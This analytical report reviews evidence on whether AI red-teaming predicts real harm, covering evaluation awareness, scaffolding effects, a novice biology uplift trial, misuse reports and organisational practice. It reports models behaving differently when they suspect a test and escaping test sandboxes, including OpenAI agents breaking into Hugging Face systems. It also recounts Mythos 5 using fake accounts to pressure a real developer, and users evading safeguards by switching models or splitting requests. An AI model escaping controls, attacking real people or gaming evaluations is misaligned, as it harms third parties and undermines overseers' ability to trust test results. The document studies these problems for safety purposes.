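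None of these tests resembles red-teaming in which someone tries to talk a chatbot into a harmful reply. A red-teamer and a real attacker can send the same message, so the model may have few clues about which of them sent it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about such requests in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a request for a test. It added the symbol for 99.7% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 14.8% of real messages from WildChat, and only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

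Before this training, the same model's reasoning raised the possibility of an evaluation in 14.0% of the HarmBench cases and 9.5% of the WildChat cases. Both before and after the training, the rates for harmful requests and real messages were within ten percentage points of each other. Test recognition may therefore distort this kind of red-teaming less than it distorts tests of a model's own conduct, though results from one mid-sized model aren't conclusive. Well-known jailbreak wordings may also be easier to recognise, since the model's reasoning before this training raised the possibility of an evaluation in 29.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts.

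### Why a model's own remarks are a poor guide

Developers usually report how often a model volunteers that it suspects a test, which can be misleading because a model can detect more tests while mentioning them less often. Donnelly and colleagues cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 detected evaluations at a rate of 45.5%, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

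How often models are found to mention, unprompted, that they are being tested also depends on whether the evaluator can read their full reasoning or only a summary. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's values shape its answers, compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8. An automated judge found clear awareness of a test in 5.1% of the full versions and 2.6% of the summaries. It found weak signs, such as a remark that the prompt was an attempt at manipulation, in 53% of the full versions and 29% of the summaries.

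Researchers would like to detect unspoken awareness from a model's internal activity instead. Donnelly and colleagues tested three families of tools for this on their modified Qwen, because they could check the results against the symbol in its answers. None of the tools did consistently better than chance, even though the model relied on obvious cues.

Evaluators have become more open about this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Models that can tell tests from real use could also hide their capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who led the international safety report, warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected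 before release.

### Whether suspecting a test changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in use, just as a driver who knows they are being examined may drive as usual.

Let a be the share of test requests that a model takes for tests, and b the share of real requests that it wrongly takes for tests. Suppose it fails at rate r when it suspects a test and at rate s when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

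failure rate in use − failure rate under test = (a − b) × (s − r)

For example, if a is 90%, b is 5%, r is 2% and s is 10%, the failure rate will be 2.8% in the test and 9.6% in use. If r and s are equal, the gap is zero even when the model recognises every test. OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.2 are evidence about a and b, but not about r and s.

To estimate r and s, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. Donnelly and colleagues summarise several such experiments. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being evaluated in models' reasoning, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of tests. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. In 2026, Knecht and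 colleagues added or removed remarks about being evaluated in the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

Other work has found that models which mention a test often behave more safely. This is weaker evidence, because the most alarming situations may both look most like tests and make models most careful. Deckenbach and colleagues reported that models may score as safer because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention a test. Together, the experiments suggest that suspicion changes behaviour in some models and tasks, but they don't provide a standard correction that a developer could apply to its test results.

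Williams and colleagues had monitors rate from 0 to 100 how much GPT-5.2's reasoning about tests and oversight had influenced its decisions. Reasoning about oversight had an average score of 50.5 in tests for scheming and 72.7 in tests for reward hacking, compared with 0.08 in real traffic. These scores are another model's interpretation of GPT-5.2's reasoning, and the researchers didn't rerun the tasks without the reasoning about tests and oversight to see what GPT-5.2 would have done.

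A check that takes less work is to discard the cases in which a model mentioned a test and see whether the finding still holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) did this for 15 models, after finding that faithfulness differed between cues from users and cues from tools. Models mentioned an evaluation more often with user cues (2.7%) than with tool cues (0.9%). Discarding those cases didn't remove the difference in faithfulness, and in some models it grew slightly. But the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express.

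Anthropic has tried to link its newest models' awareness of being tested to their decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes the method Anthropic documented for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it. The judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices safer, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether to expect more or less harm in use than the audit found.

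### An incident in which the model took real people for simulated ones

The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. It may also behave worse if it decides that nobody can get hurt.

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

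*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

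Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nobody real was involved. The incident supports this advice, since the model reached the same conclusion in a case that involved real people.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations are that training improved and that the newer models noticed the evaluation, and a lower failure rate in the test is consistent with both.

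AISI also ran the exercise without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release, such as Fable 5. The nine runs are good evidence of what the model itself would do, but they don't show how often a customer's product would do the same.

### The same model inside different software

Developers often build a model into a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, extra instructions or a sequence of steps. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much scaffolding changes safety benchmark results. Six leading models answered largely the same questions in four ways, producing 60,112 scored answers. The questions covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

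In the direct condition, the model received only the question. The ReAct scaffold let the model reason, use a simple tool such as a calculator, look at the result and continue for up to five rounds. In the "multi-agent" scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, which the first copy could then revise once. In the "map-reduce" scaffold, the model divided the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results.

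| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with a critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
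| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The changes are in percentage points, and Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy. On average, map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, while the other two scaffolds made little difference. The ReAct result may not apply to products with more powerful tools, because Gringras gave the models no web access and they didn't use a tool at all in about three-quarters of the ReAct cases.

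The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. With map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted agreeing with the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions. The average change across the five models tested for sycophancy was only 0.4 points, so a developer relying on it would have badly misjudged both models.

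Map-reduce lowered benchmark scores partly because most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the model usually lost the answer options when it divided up a question. Gringras inspected 423 of these sub-questions and found signs of answer options in only eight. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. A benchmark score can therefore fall because the software has garbled the question, even if the model is no more likely to give harmful answers.

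### Multiple-choice tests and open questions

That finding led Gringras to ask how much the answer format alone matters. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without a list of options, giving 4,400 answers. The table shows the share of answers that were safe or, for general-knowledge questions, correct.

| Subject of the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
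| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the three safety subjects, models scored between about 5 and 20 percentage points higher on the open-ended versions than on the multiple-choice ones. The format can also change which model scores higher. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 when the models chose from a list (57.1% versus 42.1%), but less often when they wrote their own answers (60.0% versus 75.0%).

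These gaps combine the effects of format and scoring, because Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers with a program that picked out the chosen letter and the open ones with an AI judge. They therefore don't show that models become safer when the options are removed. But people rarely give a chatbot a list of lettered replies to choose from, so a developer with only a multiple-choice score would have to guess how well it applies to ordinary use.

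The study's benchmarks measure everyday conduct, not resistance to attack, so it doesn't show how a scaffold would change an attack success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the experiment's software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The surrounding software mattered more in another study, which Gringras cites. Across 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

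Small differences in design can also matter. On 50 of the bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points. A version in LangChain, a widely used toolkit, let every step see the original question and lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Neither figure is precise with so few questions, but the contrast is a reason to test the actual product rather than a similar system.

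### New instructions, tools and updates

A developer can change a system's behaviour without changing the model or the number of steps. In another experiment, Gringras kept the same sequence of four calls to the model and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Much of the loss came from models saying they couldn't tell when the passage did contain the answer, which they did 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4% in the comparison condition. Equally strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised scores on the misconception questions by up to 18.7 points.

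Most products have a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A developer can rewrite it quickly, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began to flatter its users, and a firm that builds on someone else's model usually writes its own. If the original developer's red team tested the model with different instructions, the results may not hold for that firm's customers.

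New tools change both what a system does and how much damage it can cause. Without internet access, Mythos 5 might have written the same plans, but it couldn't have contacted a real developer. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Suppose a company red-teams a customer service chatbot in March. Over the next three months, it rewrites the system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier, adds a memory of past conversations, and switches to a cheaper filter. None of these changes involves a new model, so the company may not repeat the tests, even though customers are now using a different system from the one it tested.

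Changes can also make a product safer, as Anthropic's classifiers did. The earlier results then overstate the risk to the public.

### More realistic tests, and how to tell whether they work

Supporters of realistic testing reply that developers can narrow both differences. All three measures of awareness in OpenAI's simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ChatGPT traffic. That was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations rather than ones begun by an older model.

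*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find out why a model classifies a task as a likely test. AISI collected tasks that its own staff had given to Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran summaries of them in its test environment. If the model classifies a task as a likely test there but not in the original setting, the environment is probably responsible, and engineers can try to fix it. If the task itself is the cause, a fix may be impossible, because many of the worst dangers arise only in situations where nobody yet uses these models. For example, a chatbot put in charge of a power station would have good reason to classify the situation as a test, even if the controls were realistic.

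For such tasks, developers can try to make the model behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks for this in its published constitution for Claude, telling the model to act as though the consequences may be real. In the formula, realism brings a closer to b, and consistency brings r closer to s. Either alone would close the gap.

The recognition rates a and b could match for reasons unrelated to the requests that matter, so a match isn't enough to show that the gap has closed. An experiment on behaviour would provide stronger evidence. Researchers would take the same tasks, randomly vary the signs that suggest a test, and have the same judge count the failures in each group. They would then compare those failure rates with the rate in real use on similar tasks.

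To account for the product around the model, the developer would have to test the exact version it plans to release and record the system prompt, tools and filters with the results. After each significant change, it would repeat the same tests on the old and new versions. It could also forecast how the change will affect the harm rate and then check the forecast, as OpenAI did for new models.

Gringras decided in advance that two conditions would count as equivalent if they differed by less than two percentage points. This is stricter than finding no statistically significant difference, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. For ReAct, the plausible range for the average change ran from −1.2 to −0.3 points, so it counted as equivalent. A two-point margin is reasonable for a common fault such as sycophancy but far too wide for rare harms. Two points is 2,000 failures per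 100,000 replies, more than 300 times the rate at which GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies about self-harm.

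## Whether harmful outputs lead to harm in the world

Red-teaming tests only count harmful replies, so they don't measure how much harm those replies cause in the world. This would be true even if a system failed exactly as often in use as under test and judges agreed on which replies were harmful. For example, a chatbot may break its developer's rules by explaining how to disable a burglar alarm without any burglary taking place.

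A model's explanation of how to disable a home alarm can lead to a burglary only if the person asking is a burglar rather than a homeowner who has lost the manual. The explanation also has to be correct for that alarm and include something the burglar couldn't easily have found elsewhere. The burglar then needs the skill to follow it, and still has to get past the locks, the dog and the neighbours.

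Some harms need far fewer steps. If a chatbot reveals somebody's medical records, or tells a suicidal person that things are hopeless, the reply can do damage as soon as someone reads it.

Suppose N people try to cause harm with an AI system's help. Let s₀ be the share who would succeed without AI and s₁ the share who succeed with it. The AI then adds N × (s₁ − s₀) successful attempts. If 1,000 people try and AI raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, it adds ten. Wrong answers, poor practical skills and physical security all keep s₁ down, while good library books raise s₀. More people may also try because AI is available, which raises N. Researchers call the gain from having AI "uplift", and an attack success rate doesn't measure it.

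### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One fear about biological weapons is that a chatbot could let untrained people do laboratory work that used to require an expert. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The internet group had search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but software blocked AI tools. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some of their questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being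 assigned to a group, and nobody could ask an expert for help.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that posed no serious danger. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

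| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among the 128 who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

There was no significant difference in the success rate, the main outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

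The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted every participant. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

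Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They ran this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered outcome. The significant result for growing cells also needs caution, because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons.

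The participants' chats suggest why AI didn't help more. Models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells but often made mistakes about the materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely for novices using those models, but the trial can't rule out a doubling of the odds.

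The study is also evidence about how well people can judge a model's danger from its test scores. Models were already outperforming experts on some written biology tests. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, and the benefit they expected from AI didn't appear.

### Why the 2025 result does not settle the question for later models

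Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and participants could use GPT-5 only for the last 15 days. Some of the obstacles they faced may have shrunk since then. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice in getting useful answers. Manual skill is harder to learn from a chatbot, but Hong and colleagues point out that future tools could show novices what to do instead of describing it. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

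The researchers also made the task easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they made it harder by stopping everyone after eight weeks and allowing no outside help, while a real attacker might take a year and recruit a friend with a biology degree.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that evaluations of 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 clearly showed they couldn't give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence is no longer certain for current models. This uncertainty doesn't show that current models would help novices in the lab. Finding out would take another trial, with current models and many more participants.

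### Propaganda, theft and weapons in developers' reports

The volunteers in a trial mean no harm, so researchers get their evidence about people who do largely from developers' reports of the misuse they have caught.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

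OpenAI rates influence campaigns for impact on a scale from 1 to 6. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, Johnson (2026) reports that few rise above a 2, but that the Russian campaign got a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. During protests in Bolivia, for instance, the Russian group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, which the government had to deny.

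The scale is useful because it grades consequences rather than replies. But a denial or a fact-check shows only that a claim spread, not whether anyone voted or acted differently. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT helped the campaigns. OpenAI said both closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Employees, not ChatGPT, produced most of the fake centre's original research. The Russian operators might have achieved much the same without a chatbot, at greater expense.

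The case for uplift is stronger in computer crime. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another of their attacks, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These intrusions had real victims, and none of the attackers needed to learn a manual skill.

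Even with a model's help, people building physical weapons face other barriers. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong.

### Whether red teams had tested for these uses

Red-teamers have tried for years to get models to write fake news and political propaganda, and Microsoft's testers succeeded with Phi-3.5-MoE. They had less reason to test most of the requests described in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). Huo reports that the Russians used the chatbot to update their bosses, and the Iranians used it to improve long articles and draft pitches to editors. A judge looking at any of these replies would see ordinary office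 work.

The same difficulty appears in Anthropic's cases. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, as part of a scheme to get around European trade controls. Anthropic calls the individual requests mundane. The rocket builders split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed what the work was for. A red team that sends a prompt and scores the reply can't reproduce this. It would have to act as an organisation for weeks, and its judge would have to read all the sessions together.

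For conventional weapons, testing came partly after misuse. Anthropic's rules already prohibited weapons design, but its September report listed the development of weapons software as a new category of misuse. Its red team produced new evaluations of these abilities alongside the report, and the company added classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

Developers had tested most in biology, and the cases there show both what safeguards achieve and how people get around them. Anthropic's classifiers blocked its strongest models from helping one researcher with work on a dangerous flu virus, so the researcher used weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, if Claude would refuse a request, a reseller's platform sent it to a competitor's model. Red-teaming Claude would have been reassuring in both cases, but in the second the user could still get an answer. Anthropic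 says the people involved were working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm.

### What reports of detected misuse leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones, and says they aren't typical. The published cases are also very few compared with the 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned between July and December 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). That total doesn't measure serious harm either, because it covers every kind of policy violation.

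Nobody knows how many operations the developers missed. Careless criminals are easier to catch, so the reports may give a misleading picture of who misuses AI and how. If a company reports twice as many cases this year as last, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it.

Developers could estimate how many malicious operations they have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they failed to count. Suppose two teams search the same records independently. One finds 60 malicious operations, the other finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's cases, so its 40 cases are probably about a third of all cases, which puts the total near 120. Together the teams have found 80, leaving about 40 undetected. The estimate will be too low if the most careful operators evade both teams, which is likely.

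Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and may use different models at different stages. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may not appear in any developer's records.

An absence of cases is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which it says have strong safeguards. This could be evidence that testing and fixing models reduces misuse, but Fable 5 had been on general release for only part of the period, and a skilled attacker might have escaped notice.

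### Agents whose outputs are actions

A chatbot's bad advice causes harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent can carry out its own plan by running programs, sending messages or logging in to other computers. A single failure by an agent may therefore be both the harmful output and the harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained some private data.

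No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They discussed tasks on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores.

Most of the obstacles that slow down a human wrongdoer were missing here. No one needed to have bad intentions, because the agents were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. They also had the technical skill to test their ideas by trying them. The remaining obstacles were the barriers isolating the test, the limits on what the agents could access, and the chance that someone would notice.

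Other disclosures followed within weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) covers similar incidents at Anthropic. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI had disclosed two more cases on the same day that the UK's AI Security Institute described its own incident with Mythos 5. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online in the UK evaluation.

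These incidents can't be used to estimate how customers' agents behave, because OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to test their capabilities, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own judgment after the event, and detecting an attack is only useful if something then stops it.

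The record of an incident may begin well after the incident itself. The agents left their first message in May, and an OpenAI team saw some of the activity later that month. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about it, and the alert that exposed all of the activity came on July 19. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. If a developer can overlook this on its own computers, companies that rent an agent will probably overlook more.

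### When test results overstate or understate the danger

A red-teaming result overstates the danger when the forbidden answer is wrong or easy to find elsewhere, or when acting on it takes skills and equipment that the person asking lacks. In mid-2025, if the person asking was a novice, this was probably true of many alarming answers about biology.

Red-teaming results understate the danger when the harm comes from many innocent-looking requests, when people combine several models, or when an agent can act before anyone reads its output.

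The same answer can be nearly useless to one person and valuable to another. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled to assemble DNA, while the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases already had training, colleagues and, in some cases, laboratories. An expert needs less help to succeed, but may also gain less from a chatbot, because their chance of success without one is already high. Any estimate of harm therefore depends on which attacker the threat model assumes.

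### Records that would connect test failures to incidents

Investigators could find out how well red-teaming predicts harm by comparing each serious incident with the earlier test results. They would need to know which version of the model was involved, which safeguards were on, what the user or agent did across all sessions, and what damage followed. They would also need the red team's pre-release findings, including failures the developer decided not to fix.

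Suppose a red team lists 200 kinds of failure before a release, and investigators record 40 serious incidents in the following year. If ten of the incidents trace back to ten different failures on the list, the red team anticipated a quarter of the recorded incidents, and 5% of its listed failures led to known harm. The red team could use the other 30 incidents to decide what to test next.

The developer may have prevented harm by fixing some of the other 190 failures, so they wouldn't all be false alarms. The records have to include the date of each repair so that investigators can compare the failures the developer repaired before release with equally serious ones it left alone. If the unrepaired failures led to many more incidents, that would be evidence that the repairs worked. Investigators would also need to know how many people used each version, since a product with ten times as many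 users will tend to have more incidents even if it is no more dangerous.

Developers hold most of this information, but victims and the police often hold the rest. Legal duties to report serious incidents may bring some of it together, but nobody could match a report to a test if it described only the damage.

When an incident involves a conversation, the developer could also replay the requests through the tests and safeguards it had at release. If the judge it used then passes every reply, the red team was looking for the wrong thing. If the judge flags them, the developer had a test that could detect the problem, and investigators can then ask whether anyone ran it on similar requests and what the developer did with the result.

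## Whether organisations act on what red teams find

A red team that finds a serious fault usually can't fix it or hold back the product. It reports the fault, and engineers and managers decide what to do. Their decision depends partly on earlier choices about which harms to test for and how many failures to tolerate.

### From a principle to a release at Microsoft

Microsoft turns its AI principles into requirements through an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which it first wrote in 2019. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a new version that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop. The new version has core requirements for all models, platforms and applications, plus extra ones for particular cases, such as agents, or chatbots that people confide in.

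For those chatbots, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour, boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement", and stronger safeguards for young people. Testers can easily check whether a chatbot claims to miss the user, but entanglement is much harder to test for because it develops in the user over weeks and may not show in any single reply.

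Microsoft's product teams start by answering a few factual questions about what they are building, and an automatic process directs them to the requirements that apply. This means non-experts don't have to judge the risk themselves. But a wrong answer could mean that nobody tests for an important harm, and Microsoft has added quality checks to the process.

The team then decides which risks to focus on. For the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, the developers chose explicit violence, nudity and child safety. Stereotyped pictures of women or ethnic minorities are not on that list, although a commitment to fairness would seem to cover them. Microsoft's central collection of benchmarks includes fair representation of people, so another team may test for what the developers leave out.

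Microsoft gives a product a further "Sensitive Use" review if it could cause serious physical or psychological injury, threaten human rights, or have a major effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, such as access to healthcare. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features.

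The company's central red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, about one for every 25 of those reviews. The periods for the two figures only partly overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but most of the reviewed features probably didn't get an operation of their own. That fits the company's policy. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, the central team handles pre-release testing of the highest-risk systems.

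All these figures measure activity. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* also states that its reviews and red-teaming covered every new model in its Phi series. Two companies that each carried out 2,500 reviews would report the same total even if one approved every product and the other stopped 200 launches. To judge whether reviews make a difference, readers would need to know how many ended in a repair, a delay or a refusal.

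The release threshold is also hard to determine. Microsoft aims to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", and its Bug Bar scale sorts AI flaws by type and severity. This helps engineers decide what to fix first, but a manager deciding whether to release also needs to know how often a flaw occurs.

The managers may not have good figures for this. In the same report, Microsoft acknowledges that its researchers found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and the use of AI judges.

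After release, Microsoft relies partly on reports of problems. Its Security Response Center processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and the company wrote plans for responding to 13 kinds of AI incident. It is also developing internal tools that would show product teams and senior managers adversarial test results alongside incident data. Microsoft says the tools are for tracking risks and compliance, but the same records could show whether the red team had anticipated later incidents.

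### Values that are harder to test than rules

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

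This may help a model in situations that nobody foresaw, but it leaves testers with more to interpret. Suppose a user asks for blunt criticism of a eulogy she wrote for her father. One judge may think a frank reply respects her wishes, while another thinks it shows too little care. Somebody at the company has to write scoring instructions that settle such cases before anyone can calculate a failure rate. Those instructions determine what the value means, at least for the test.

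A clear written commitment isn't enough either. The Model Spec's guidance against sycophancy didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### What 17 red teamers said about their work

Outsiders rarely see how organisations decide what to do about a red team's findings. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose to interview practitioners partly because companies often red-team in confidential settings that researchers can't observe. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) also used interviews, with more direct questions about bosses, colleagues and deadlines. Its 17 participants all worked in China and included company testers, outside contractors, engineers who did red-teaming on the side and five university researchers.

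Many described testing that came too late to change much. Eleven said testing began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before public release. Fixing a flaw in the basic design at that point means expensive rework and a missed deadline. One contractor said that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the testers should let the engineers defending the system (the "blue team") win.

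Another contractor tested weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system data. The team also produced fake disaster warnings. Managers at first thought these might work as social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

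Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They use "organisational inertia" for cases where testers find little because of how the company has set up the work. One participant said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in that training and miss others. Another recalled a manager telling the team to skip any attack already described online because the engineers would have fixed it, though a red team could have tested that assumption in an afternoon.

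They also describe companies that aim only to avoid punishment. An outside expert tested a government chatbot by trying to make it repeat the four to five thousand sensitive terms on an official list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company was content to be the second least compliant in its industry on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and the safest company would give customers a worse experience.

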